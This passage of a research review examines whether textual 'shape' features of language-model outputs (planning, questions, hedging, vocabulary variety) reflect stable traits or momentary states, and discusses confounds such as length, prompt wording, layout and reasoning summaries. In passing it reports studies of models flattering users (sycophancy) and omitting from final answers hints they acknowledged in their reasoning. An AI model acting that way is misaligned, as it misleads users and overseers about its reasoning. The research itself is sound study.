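where μ is the overall level, α the effect of the task, β the effect of the harness, γ the effect of the model and e whatever is left. They then subtracted the estimated α and β. If planning made up 40% of a run's labels, but the task usually added 10 percentage points and the harness 5, the adjusted figure would be 25%. Including γ matters because one model may account for most of the runs in a harness. Without γ, the calculation could mistake that model's habits for an effect of the harness and remove them.

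Each feature then had to pass three filters.

The stability filter checks that a model's average on a task doesn't depend on a few unusual runs. Zhao and colleagues randomly split each model's runs on each task into two halves, averaged the feature in each half, and calculated the correlation r between the two sets of averages. Because each half has only half the data, r understates how reliable the full average is. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this:

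reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

If r is 0.60, the reliability is 1.20 / 1.60, or 0.75, so the feature would pass the 0.7 threshold. The researchers averaged the result over ten random splits.

The cross-task filter checks whether models keep roughly the same relative positions on different tasks. For each pair of tasks with at least four models in common, Zhao and colleagues correlated the models' averages on the two tasks. The mean of these correlations had to be at least 0.3, which is about as consistent as human behavior tends to be across situations. A correlation based on four models is very noisy, but averaging over many pairs reduces the noise.

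The discriminability filter checks how much models differ. It uses the intra-class correlation, the share of the remaining variance that lies between models:

ICC = variance between models / (variance between models + variance within models)

The threshold is 0.10, which is lenient. A feature at the threshold has 90% of its variance between runs of the same model, so one run reveals little about which model produced it. Averages are much better. The general Spearman-Brown formula for the average of k runs is

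reliability = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

With an ICC of 0.10 and 30 runs, the reliability is 3 / 3.9, or 0.77.

Of the 318 features, 179 passed the stability filter, 118 of those also passed the cross-task filter, and 79 passed all three.

| Kind of feature | Example | Tested | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | share of labels that are planning | 12 | 7 |
| Co-occurrence | planning and reasoning in the same step | 46 | 1 |
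| Transition | planning in the step after an evaluation | 103 | 14 |
| Stage | share of planning in the last third of the run | 50 | 9 |
| Language | share of words that are "we" and similar | 107 | 48 |

The best single feature was the use of "we", with a reliability of 0.99, a cross-task correlation of 0.71 and an ICC of 0.49. The share of planning scored 0.96, 0.52 and 0.24 on the same measures. The selection was fairly robust, since 18 of the 31 action features and 38 of the 48 language features passed every time when the researchers repeated the analysis leaving out each kind of task in turn.

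### What happened to questions, options and timing

The study doesn't show whether question rate is a trait, because none of its action features counts questions separately. It classes clarifying questions as grounding, together with commands to run code. The share of grounding passed the study's test, but that is weak evidence about questions. The study doesn't count alternatives separately either, and classes them as reasoning, together with summaries, comparisons and inferences.

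Only one feature that passed involves deciding, and it measures how often planning follows a decision. The measure of how often a model decides did not pass. Evaluating, the action closest to checking, also passed only in combination with what came next. The share of reflection, which includes correcting errors, passed. Among the language features, LIWC's categories for certainty and all-or-none words passed, but its category for tentative words is not among the features that passed.

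The timing features did worse than the table suggests. For each action, Zhao and colleagues calculated its average position in the run, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and how much more common it was in the last third than in the first. All 20 of these features failed. The nine stage features that passed measure how common an action is in one part of the run, and they seem to reflect how common it is overall. For example, models that plan a lot early on also plan a lot in the middle and at the end. The study therefore offers no evidence that models have a characteristic moment for deciding.

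Poor labels could explain some of these failures. On 56 steps that a person also labeled, GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with that person (kappa) was only 0.30 overall. It was 0.24 for deciding, 0.11 for grounding and slightly below zero for evaluating. The figure for deciding is very uncertain because the person found only four steps that contained a decision. A behavior that rare is also hard to measure in a single run.

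The same labels raise doubts about some features that passed. If GPT-OSS-120B labels every "Next, I'll" as planning, a model that often uses the phrase will get a high planning score on every task, whether or not it plans more. The feature can still pass a reliability test because the mistake is consistent.

### Six factors and the models' self-reports

Many of the 79 features overlap. Zhao and colleagues used factor analysis to find groups of features, called factors, that rise and fall together across models. They found two factors in the action features and four in the language features.

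| Factor | What a high-scoring model does | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | states what it will do next at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
| Deliberate | analyzes what it has just seen before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Talkative | writes full sentences with many function words | GPT-4o | GPT-5 Codex |
| Responsible | writes "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen3.6-27B |
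| Energetic | narrates its own checking, with words like "Great" | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | GPT-5.6 |
| Absolutist | uses many words like "not", "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.6 |

The researchers named the factors afterwards, and some of the names are misleading. "Talkative" has nothing to do with length, and a model can say "please" without being responsible. The absolutist factor was the least stable when they left out a task.

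The factors barely correlated with the models' descriptions of themselves on a standard personality questionnaire. Energetic models hardly rated themselves as more extraverted (r = 0.07). In people, correlations between such matching pairs are typically around 0.30. With at most 80 models, the 95% interval around 0.07 extends to about 0.3, so we can't rule out a link as strong as the human one from that pair alone. But none of the matching pairs came close to significance. The largest correlation among them, 0.20, was in the wrong direction, and the largest in the expected direction was 0.12, between planful behavior and conscientiousness.

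Unreliable questionnaires are probably not the main reason that models' answers about themselves differ from their behavior. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a questionnaire written for models, on which their answers correlated at 0.965 or more between runs. A gap between answers and behavior remained, so a model can evidently give consistent but inaccurate descriptions of itself.

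### Why these filters can discard a signal of state

Like authorship methods, these filters keep features that reflect a model's stable habits and can discard features that reflect its current state. This happens in an invented example with two models and two features, where each model is undecided in half of its runs.

| | Feature A, model X | Feature A, model Y | Feature B, model X | Feature B, model Y |
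|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided runs | 10% | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Settled runs | 10% | 30% | 5% | 5% |

Feature A has an ICC of 1 but doesn't indicate whether a model is undecided. Feature B indicates this perfectly, but its ICC is 0 because both models average 20%, so the filters would discard it. The ICC formula counts a change of state as variance within models, just like random noise.

Psychologists have found the same conflict. In the Stroop task, people name the ink color of a printed word, which is harder when the word names a different color. The effect appears even in small samples, but Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) argue in *The reliability paradox* that such robust tasks are poor at measuring differences between individuals. *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* explains that an effect is easiest to detect when everyone shows it to a similar degree, which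 leaves few stable differences between people to measure. *Reliability and statistical power* also uses the Stroop task to argue that a test can have high statistical power and low test–retest reliability.

Suppose the Stroop effect averages 80 milliseconds, with a true standard deviation of 10 between people and a measurement error of 20. The reliability is 10² / (10² + 20²), or 0.2, so a person's score barely predicts their score the next week. But in a group of 30 people, the average effect would be about 20 standard errors above zero.

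For *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language*, Carlier, Niemeijer and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people about their emotions ten times a day for two weeks and collected their speech and typing. They studied momentary emotions (states) by standardizing each person's scores around that person's own average, and lasting emotional tendencies (traits) by comparing the averages across people. Language correlated with states at up to 0.25, while no correlation with traits remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The state analysis had about 1,000 voice recordings and the trait analysis only about 50 speakers, so the difference doesn't show that language reflects states better than traits.

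Some evidence suggests that the variation within a model is more than noise. In Mehta's experiment, agents got 82 to 87% of questions right when their ten runs followed at most two different paths, and 41 to 65% when they followed four or more. The gap remained after controls for difficulty. But the number of paths describes a whole set of runs, so it doesn't show what state any one run was in.

A feature can reflect both a trait and a state if models have different usual levels and each varies around its own. Even for the use of "we", just over half of the variance was within models. So neither passing nor failing the filters is evidence against a feature as a signal of state. The timing features may have failed because they are noisy or because they depend on what happens in each run.

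### Testing the reliability of a state signal

Diary studies estimate how reliably a questionnaire measures changes within a person separately from how reliably it measures differences between people. *The modified German subjective vitality scale (SVS-GM)* cites reliabilities of 0.93 for changes and 0.97 for differences on a three-item questionnaire about energy. *Capturing affective states in everyday life* also checks whether mood scales are sensitive to change, which they must be to track moods.

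A researcher can also return a model to the same state many times, because all continuations of the same text start from the same activations, apart from small rounding differences.

To test question rate, the researcher could give one model 50 requests, run each ten times, cut every run at 500 tokens and sample 20 continuations from each cut. That gives 500 starting points and 10,000 continuations. The steps would then be:

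1. Calculate the question rate in the first 500 new tokens of each continuation.
2. Subtract the average for that request, which makes this a within-question comparison.
3. Split the continuations from each starting point into two sets of ten and average each set.
4. Correlate the two averages across all the starting points and apply the Spearman-Brown formula.

A high result would mean that question rate repeats when the model starts from the same state and differs when it starts from another.

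The researcher should also report the reliability of a single continuation, because a user normally sees only one. Suppose that a tenth of the variance left after step 2 lies between starting points. The average of 20 continuations then has a reliability of 2 / 2.9, or 0.69, but one continuation has a reliability of only 0.10. A feature's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of the feature's reliability. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a test with a reliability of 0.40, whose correlation with even a perfectly measured quantity can't exceed about 0.63. For the single continuation, the limit would be 0.32.

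Even high reliability would not show that the shared state is uncertainty. A text that already contains three questions may lead to more because models tend to continue in the same style. The researcher would therefore need to run a forced-answer test at each cut and compare undecided and settled starting points that contain the same number of questions.

The last step is to repeat the experiment on other tasks and with reworded requests. A measure of a trait should rank models in the same order from task to task. A signal of a model's state has to increase again whenever the experiment puts the model in that state. For example, if being undecided raises a model's question rate by 8 percentage points when it writes code, it should also raise the rate when the model plans a trip, even if the model usually asks twice as many questions about travel.

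## What else changes the shape of a text

A feature can repeat reliably and still reflect something other than the model's state. Comparing replies to the same question controls for difficulty, and subtracting the usual effects of each task and harness controls for differences between them. Comparing a model's breadth with its usual level accounts for narrowing from post-training. But these controls don't rule out effects of reply length, prompt wording or required layout, and they don't help a researcher who can read only a summary of the reasoning.

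### Length

Researchers design shape features to be independent of length, but length often affects them anyway. Suppose each sentence a model writes has a 5% chance of being a question, however long the reply is. The chance that a reply of n sentences contains at least one question is

P = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each sentence independently has a 5% chance of being a question, the probability that a reply contains at least one question is 0.40 for a 10-sentence reply and 0.87 for a 40-sentence reply. A researcher who records only whether each reply contains a question would conclude that the model asks more than twice as often when it writes at length. The behavior labels in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* have the same weakness, because a longer trace gives every behavior more chances to appear.

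Dividing by the number of sentences fixes this only for things that build up steadily through a text, not for things that happen once per reply, such as a closing offer. In the invented example below, 5% of the model's sentences in both replies are questions about the task. In each reply, the model states its choice in the second sentence and ends with one offer of help.

| Measure | 10 sentences | 40 sentences |
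|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one question about the task | 40% | 87% |
| Expected questions about the task, per sentence | 5% | 5% |
| Closing offers, per sentence | 10% | 2.5% |
| Position of the choice, as a share of the reply | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The longer reply appears to contain fewer offers and an earlier commitment, but the replies differ only in how much text follows the second sentence.

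The simplest way to control for length is to compare equal amounts of text, such as the first 10 sentences of each reply. Features that appear once per reply, such as a closing offer, should be counted separately, because this sample would include them in a short reply but could cut them from a long one. Researchers can also include length as a variable in the statistical model. This can remove part of a real signal, because uncertainty might lead a language model to produce both longer replies and more questions, so it is best to report the result with and without the adjustment.

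### Vocabulary variety

The standard measure of vocabulary variety is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Although it is already a rate, it falls as a text grows. In the settled reply about storing photographs, the ratio is 6/6, or 1.00, after one sentence, 28/30, or 0.93, after two, and 38/43, or 0.88, at the end. It falls because the reply reuses words such as "a", "the" and "to", not because the writing becomes duller. As a text goes on, new words become rarer, so the total grows faster than the number of different words.

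Options behave in much the same way. A long reply will usually name fewer new options per sentence than a short one, because there are only so many sensible places to keep photographs. The Distinct score, a measure of variety in AI-generated text, applies the type-token ratio to short sequences of words, so it has the same problem, as *User Simulation with Large Language Models for Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2023) points out.

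One correction is to calculate the ratio for every stretch of, say, 50 consecutive words and average the results. This moving window makes texts of different lengths comparable, but it misses repetition at longer range, such as a phrase that recurs every 200 words.

Another correction is the Measure of Textual Lexical Diversity (MTLD), which is the average number of words it takes for the ratio to fall to a fixed level. *Reviews Matter* (2018), a study of fan fiction, describes the procedure. A program reads the text word by word and keeps a running type-token ratio. When the ratio falls to 0.72 or below, the program counts one "factor" and starts again from the next word. Any words left over at the end count as part of a factor, depending on how far the ratio has fallen from 1 towards 0.72. If N is the number of words and F the number of factors,

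MTLD = N / F

Suppose a 300-word reply contains four full factors and some leftover words with a ratio of 0.86. That ratio is halfway from 1 to 0.72, so F is 4.5, and 300 divided by 4.5 is about 67. The program then repeats the process from the end of the text to the beginning. If F is 4 in that direction, the result is 75. The final score is the average of the two results, about 71.

MTLD is unreliable for short texts. The settled reply's type-token ratio never falls to 0.72, so its score of 104 comes entirely from a partial factor. Replacing one of its words with a repeat would lower the score to 86. *PSI-Bench* (2026), which evaluates simulated patients with depression, therefore uses MTLD only on conversations where the patient's side has at least 100 tokens. *Text Complexity Classification Based on Linguistic Information* (2020) had to lower the minimum to 30 because some of its beginner-level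 texts were very short.

These details may help explain why studies disagree about whether AI text is more varied than human text. Most of the studies covered in the survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025) found AI text less varied, but two found it more varied. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) also found AI text more varied in every dataset it tested, but it used the uncorrected ratio, so differences in length could have contributed.

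In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025), the AI texts contained 90% more distinct words than the human ones, but they were also 71% longer. On a moving-window measure, the AI texts scored only 12% higher, so length explains much, but not all, of the difference in vocabulary. The best available control for length is to use a moving window or MTLD, and only on texts of at least 100 words.

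### The wording of the request

A user's tone can change how much a model hedges, even when the question stays the same. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026) tested three small commercial models on 100 questions. Half were subjective, such as whether remote work is better than office work, and half had a factual answer. Each model received each question once by itself, once with an invitation to add caveats, and once with the demand "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me." GPT-4o-mini scored the 900 responses, one per combination, from 0 (no hedging) to 4 (excessive hedging).

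| Average hedging score | Caveats invited | Question alone | Straight answer demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective questions | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |
| Factual questions | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini, all questions | 1.26 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, all questions | 1.99 | 0.89 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, all questions | 1.53 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The scores are rough. A human rater gave the same score as GPT-4o-mini for 67 of 100 responses and was within a point for 92. But the drop on subjective questions is far too large for noise in the scores to explain.

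It is less clear that tone caused the drop. "No maybes, no qualifiers" forbids hedging, and the other version invites it, so the models may have just followed instructions. In Haase and colleagues' experiment, rewording a prompt without changing the request had little effect on how many ideas the models gave, so the request probably matters much more than its wording.

The table also shows that a prompt's wording can make a model appear to have a trait. When the prompt invited caveats, Claude Haiku 4.5 hedged much more than GPT-4o-mini. When the prompt contained only the question, the two hedged almost equally. A researcher who used only the prompt that invited caveats could have concluded that Claude Haiku 4.5 was much more cautious by nature.

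When a user demanded an immediate answer on whether it is ethical to eat meat, Claude Haiku 4.5 said "No" and then criticized its own answer as misleading. The textual commitment came in the first word only because the user had demanded it, and the hedging came afterward instead of disappearing. This happened once in 900 responses, so it shows only that such cases exist.

The form of the user's message also matters. For *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute experiment, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" A model then turned each question into ten statements on the same point, which varied in how certain the user sounded, whether the opinion belonged to "I" or "the user", and whether it was positive or negative. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all 440 messages, and two judge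 models scored the replies for sycophancy, meaning flattery, excessive agreement and similar behavior.

Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy. Replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher for sycophancy, and the more certain the user sounded, the more sycophantic the reply was. Sycophancy probably affects several shape features, though it isn't one itself. For example, a reply that opens by agreeing with the user puts validation earlier and may leave out alternatives that a balanced answer would mention.

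In ordinary chat logs, people probably state opinions on some topics and ask questions about others, so a researcher could easily mistake an effect of the user's phrasing for an effect of the topic. Dubois and colleagues avoided this by matching the content of the questions and statements. They also asked for replies of 150 to 200 words and included length in their statistical model, where it made little difference. A study of shape needs the same kind of matching, and it should also use several neutral wordings and rely only on differences that appear under all of them.

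### Banning a comma

A small instruction can change a whole response. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave seven post-trained models 40 requests for explanations, advice and analysis. They then repeated the requests, adding one of eight rules each time. Each rule banned one thing, such as commas, bullet points or the word "the", except for two that banned a pair.

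Judge models compared each restricted response with an ordinary one and rated how thoroughly each covered the topic. The restricted responses were rated 14 to 48% less comprehensive on average across the eight rules, depending on the model and the judge. In one example, a ban on commas shortened a response by Llama-3.1-8B from 685 tokens to 297. Ten human evaluators, who didn't know which responses were restricted, found a similar drop in comprehensiveness for the three models they rated.

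On average, the responses also kept only about half of the factual claims in the ordinary responses. When the rule banned bullet points, they kept 89% of the length but only 58% of the claims. Controlling for length alone is therefore not enough, since two responses of nearly equal length can differ greatly in how many points they make. The study didn't count options or questions, but a response with half the claims will probably also name fewer alternatives.

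The models could write thorough responses without commas. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had three of them write freely and then rewrite the result without commas or without "the", the rewrites kept 59 to 96% of the ordinary length, compared with 13 to 52% when the ban was part of the original request. The bans had only small and inconsistent effects on the three base models, which had not been post-trained. This supports the researchers' view that post-training teaches a limited set of response templates, and that a model falls back on a shorter template when a rule disrupts the one it would normally use.

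Their probe evidence for this view is weaker. A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, explained 51 to 94% of the variance in response length. The researchers interpret this as a plan the model has already formed. But only two thirds of the prompts had a ban, so a probe that only detected a ban could predict much of the difference in length. Such a probe would also do best on the models that a ban affected most, which is the pattern they found.

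Ordinary business instructions have similar effects. Telling Qwen-2.5-7B to skip openers such as "Certainly!" shortened its average response from 448 words to 113. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to use cautious language, as a legal department might, reduced comprehensiveness by 26%. A researcher comparing two chatbots may not know about such instructions, because companies often keep their system prompts private.

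Judges can also miss the change, because a short response can look complete to a judge that hasn't seen the longer one. When a judge scored Llama-3.1-8B's responses one at a time, quality seemed to fall by only 3.5%, compared with 23.4% when the judge saw both versions together.

To control for this, researchers should keep every standing instruction the same and change one line at a time. If the final text has to follow a style rule, the model can write freely first and apply the rule in a second pass. Researchers should then measure the shape of the first draft.

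### Layout

Layout affects the counts even when the content is identical. Suppose a model introduces a bulleted list with "You could use:", lists a drive, a cloud service and an album without full stops, and ends with "Which would you prefer?" A program that splits text only at full stops and question marks counts all of this as one question, for a question rate of 100%. A program that also splits at line breaks counts five units, for a rate of 20%. If the model had written the list as an ordinary sentence, there would be two sentences and a rate of 50%.

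Layout can also reveal what a model was told to do. In *Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content*, a researcher instructed a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to approach simple topics in different modes of thinking. The researcher then tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could identify the mode from the text alone, and whether a separate classifier could identify it from Llama's internal workings. Each of the three rounds had five modes, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

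In the second round, the modes included "structured", "compressed" and "pedagogical". Opus identified 91% of the texts correctly and the internal classifier 93%. Headings and other visible formatting made most of the modes easy to recognize.

In the third round, every mode had to produce flowing paragraphs. Opus recognized only 28% of the texts in the "Socratic" mode, which was supposed to make the model reason by asking questions. It mistook 12 of the 18 Socratic texts for plain step-by-step exposition. The internal classifier recognized about 65% of the Socratic texts. Counting questions in the finished text could therefore have missed this mode almost entirely.

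Differences between the rounds may not be due to layout alone, because the researcher also changed the modes. Requiring prose also didn't remove every clue to the mode. In the third round, a classifier that used only word counts still identified the mode of 68% of the texts, about as many as the internal classifier did. It recognized 95% of the "contrastive" texts, largely from phrases such as "in contrast".

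The samples are also very small, with 15 texts per mode in the first round and 18 in the third. For Socratic texts, the gap between Opus and the internal classifier is about seven texts. The experiment used only one model, with 3 billion parameters, so it can't show whether larger models behave the same way.

One mode in the first round was an instruction to be uncertain. Opus recognized this mode in only 1 of 15 texts and labeled the other 14 "analytical". The instruction may have failed to make the model uncertain, or the uncertainty may not have shown in the text. Either way, telling a model to be in a state is a poor way to get examples of that state.

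The experiment included a check worth copying, in which the researcher gave the model a Socratic system prompt but had the user ask for plain exposition. The internal classifier could not distinguish the resulting texts from ordinary exposition, so it was responding to what the model did rather than to the system prompt. The basic control for layout is to require the same format in every condition and set one rule for splitting lists. Researchers should also test any classifier on new topics and report how well simple word counts classify the same texts.

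### Summaries in place of reasoning

Many shape features depend on the reasoning trace, but the leading commercial models no longer show it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its Claude models as of November 2026, no setting returns the raw trace. Models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 return no reasoning text by default, but users can request a summary written by a different model.

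OpenAI doesn't return the reasoning text of GPT-6.2 Astra either, although it reports how many reasoning tokens the model used. Google has a similar policy for its Gemini 3 models, up to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and provides a token count and optional summaries. Researchers can therefore measure the length of the hidden reasoning for many commercial models, but not its shape.

A summary can't replace the missing text because it has its own shape. For example, a summary of the invented trace about Anna, Ben and Cara's race could be "I'm testing each possible winner. Ben doesn't fit the clues, so Cara must have won."

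| Measure | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 40 | 15 |
| Share of words spent on review | 40% | 0% |
| Changes of direction ("Wait", "Instead") | 2 | 0 |
| Winners tested by name | 2 | 2 |

The summary keeps the options but leaves out the checking, and it turns the abandoned attempt into a simple statement of fact. The summary might be exactly the same if the model had tried Ben twice.

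A summary can also add words. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* includes a four-sentence sample summary for the question "What is the capital of France?" One sentence suggests that it "might be nice" to mention the city's charm, and another begins "But mostly". By Vanhoyweghen and colleagues' word list, half of the sentences are hedges, although the summary calls the answer a well-known fact. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the hedging words came from the model or from the summarizer.

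Summarization can also distort the apparent timing of commitment. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that summaries were about a fifth as long as Claude models' hidden reasoning, and that 9 of 18 hidden traces from Claude Opus 4.8 stated the answer before deriving it. If a summarizer put the derivation first to make the text easier to follow, an early commitment in the trace would look like a late one.

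Missing summaries can also bias the sample. In a reply to the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, OpenAI explained that summaries for its older o3 model were more likely to be missing when a request included tools. An analysis of the available summaries would therefore have underrepresented work with tools. OpenAI also mentioned a new summary system for GPT-5. Such an update could change every measured feature even if the reasoning stayed the same.

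Anthropic's restrictions also rule out the usual forced-answer test, because Claude models from version 4.6 onwards reject requests in which the user has written the beginning of the reply. Users also can't turn off reasoning in Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI rejects requests to run GPT-6.2 Astra without it.

The final answer is a poor substitute for the trace, since a model can evidently discuss something at length in its reasoning and leave it out of the reply. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested models whose traces are visible, using prompts that contained a hint about the answer. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93% of its traces but in none of its final answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%.

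The safest control is to study reasoning features only on open models, whose full traces are available. A researcher could estimate how much a summary preserves by having another model summarize these traces and correlating each feature's value in the trace with its value in the summary. The result would be only a guide, because companies don't publish their summarizers and can change them at any time. For closed models, researchers should measure the shape of the final reply and report it as a property of the reply alone.

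## Whether shape tells more than length or sentiment

Researchers can usually see how long a model's reasoning was and how positive its reply sounds, even if the model is closed. Measuring shape takes more work, so it is worthwhile only if it adds information that length and sentiment don't. The fairest studies compare all the measures on the same outputs. Most of these studies try to predict correctness rather than a model's state.

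### Four measures on the same traces

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues compared length, sentiment, hedging and individual words in reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models got about 70% right on 4,428 mathematics problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark, and about 9% right on roughly 2,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test that covers many subjects.

Length was the number of words in the trace. For sentiment, another model rated the most positive and most negative moments of each trace from −1 to 1 and noted which came first. The gap between the two ratings was the "swing", positive if the tone rose and negative if it fell. For individual words, the researchers divided the accuracy of traces that contained the word by the model's average accuracy, so a value below 1 means those traces were less accurate than average. In table cells with two figures,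 DeepSeek-R1's comes first.

| Measure | Omni-MATH | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Length | accuracy falls by 6.2% and 3% per extra 1,000 words | no pattern |
| Sentiment swing | accuracy peaks when the tone rises slightly (about 0.1) | no pattern |
| Hedging rate (correlation with correctness) | −0.24 and −0.14 | −0.10 and −0.04 |
| Traces with the word "guess" (relative accuracy) | 0.42 and 0.80 | 0.69 and 0.76 |

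Words such as "complexity", "guess", "stuck" and "hard" were the clearest signs of a wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1 got 72.5% of the Omni-MATH problems right, but only about 30% of those where its trace contained "guess".

Hedging was a weak signal, and the correlation of −0.04 was not statistically significant. If the relationship is linear, a DeepSeek-R1 trace with a hedging rate one standard deviation above average was about 11 percentage points less likely to be right on Omni-MATH. On Humanity's Last Exam the difference was about 3 points, but that is a third of the model's accuracy. Correlations on this harder test are therefore small partly because few answers were right.

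The comparison between hedging and individual words is not quite fair. The researchers took their hedging list from earlier work on human writing, but they chose the individual words for their association with errors in these traces. A classifier trained on one benchmark with these words also worked on the other, but this is less impressive than it seems because the researchers had picked words associated with errors for both models on both benchmarks.

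Some of the 25 predictor words have little to do with doubt. "Four", "positions", "combination" and "constraints" sound like vocabulary from combinatorics. Both models did worst in discrete mathematics, which includes combinatorics, with 58% and 55% right compared with 78% and 76% in algebra. Those words may therefore indicate the topic of a problem rather than the state of the model.

Even so, a simple rule that marks an answer as wrong if its trace contains any of the five worst words worked fairly well. Its Matthews correlation (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect prediction) was 0.305 on Omni-MATH and 0.215 on Humanity's Last Exam. A rule based on the models' reported confidence scored only 0.065 and 0.085. Longer traces are more likely to contain one of the five words, so length may explain part of the success on Omni-MATH. It probably explains little of the result on Humanity's Last Exam,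 where length was unrelated to accuracy.

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues combined the measures in a neural network. Adding sentiment and hedging to the 25 words did not significantly improve its predictions, and adding length made them worse. A network that learns on Omni-MATH that long traces tend to be wrong will do worse on a test where length is unrelated to correctness. It is less clear why length also hurt predictions within a single benchmark.

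The result favors vocabulary over length and sentiment, but it provides little evidence about shape. "Guess" and "stuck" are informative because of what they mean. Of the four measures, only hedging rate resembles a shape feature, and it did not clearly beat length on Omni-MATH.

### The best case for length

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested length more widely in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, and it did much better. They used four 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, all built from Qwen2.5-32B, and ten sets of questions on subjects such as medicine, science and trivia. They treated a longer trace as a sign of lower confidence and compared this measure with the confidence the models stated.

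The table gives the average AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, across the four models and ten datasets. Guessing would score 0.5.

| How the model stated its confidence | Trace length | Stated confidence | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phrase, such as "highly likely" | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| A number from 0 to 100 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| A number for each of up to five guesses | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

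Length was about as informative as asking the model for its confidence. The two seem to contain partly different information, because standardizing and adding them gave the best result in 110 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. A practical advantage of length is that it doesn't require asking for a confidence score. When the researchers asked OpenThinker2-32B, one of the four models, only for an answer, length had an AUROC of 0.735, compared with 0.738 when they also asked for a numerical confidence score.

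Length was a much weaker signal before the models were trained to reason. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, length had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.63, depending on the prompt. Devic and colleagues attribute the change mainly to "forking tokens", words such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "wait" at which a model's probabilities are on average spread most widely over what could come next. They suggest that post-training spreads the probabilities even more widely at these points, which encourages the model to explore. A trace with many forking tokens then tends to be both long and uncertain.

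The data fit this account. In the reasoning models, the number of forking tokens in a trace usually correlated with its length at more than 0.8. For OpenThinker2-32B, length had an average AUROC of 0.728, and a count of the 50 strongest forking tokens had 0.738. Adding length to that count raised the AUROC only to 0.739.

To measure hedging, Devic and colleagues counted just six words: "maybe", "perhaps", "possibly", "considering", "however" and "or". The count was nearly as good a signal as length for three of the four models and slightly better for the fourth. But they did not divide it by the length of the trace, so it may work largely because longer traces tend to contain more of these words. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues used a rate instead, which may be why hedging looked so much weaker in their study.

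Devic and colleagues also tested whether longer outputs contain more errors because hard questions lead to both. They took 10,000 mathematics problems that a language model had rated for difficulty, and found that length still predicted errors better than chance among problems with the same rating. But problems with the same rating may not be equally hard for the model solving them. Devic and colleagues also didn't compare repeated attempts at the same problem. Feng and colleagues did, and found that shorter traces were usually more accurate, but that the failed-step fraction predicted accuracy more consistently than length did.

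The other explanation is a side effect of GRPO, a common method of training reasoning models. GRPO divides each response's reward or penalty by the response's length, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. A model could therefore learn to write longer responses when it is likely to be wrong. To test this, Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and with a corrected version that removes the division. The AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with the corrected version.

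The signal can therefore appear without the bias. But these gains of about three points are much smaller than the gap of 7 to 15 points between the chat model and the average of the four larger reasoning models. Those four learned, directly or indirectly, from traces written by DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with GRPO. They could have picked up the habit by imitation, and the small experiment doesn't rule that out.

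Length also worked poorly on SuperGPQA, the hardest of the ten datasets, where the models got 39 to 46% of questions right and length had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.64. This agrees with the lack of any pattern on Humanity's Last Exam. Length seems most useful when a model can solve many of the problems but not nearly all of them. A new shape feature for detecting errors should have to beat length on problems of that kind.

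### Short explanations of wrong labels

Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, studied explanations of a sentence or so, much shorter than reasoning traces. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read transcripts of mathematics lessons and labeled what the teacher was doing, such as restating a student's words or pressing for reasoning. They also explained each label. The researchers compared 30,300 of these labels with those of human experts.

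Explanations of wrong labels contained more tentative words, such as "might" and "could", and for most kinds of label they were also longer. The exception was the label for getting students to relate to each other's ideas, where explanations of correct labels were longer, with a median of about 22 words. A good explanation of that label has to mention the teacher and two students, which takes more words. A rule that treats long explanations as suspicious would therefore fail on this label.

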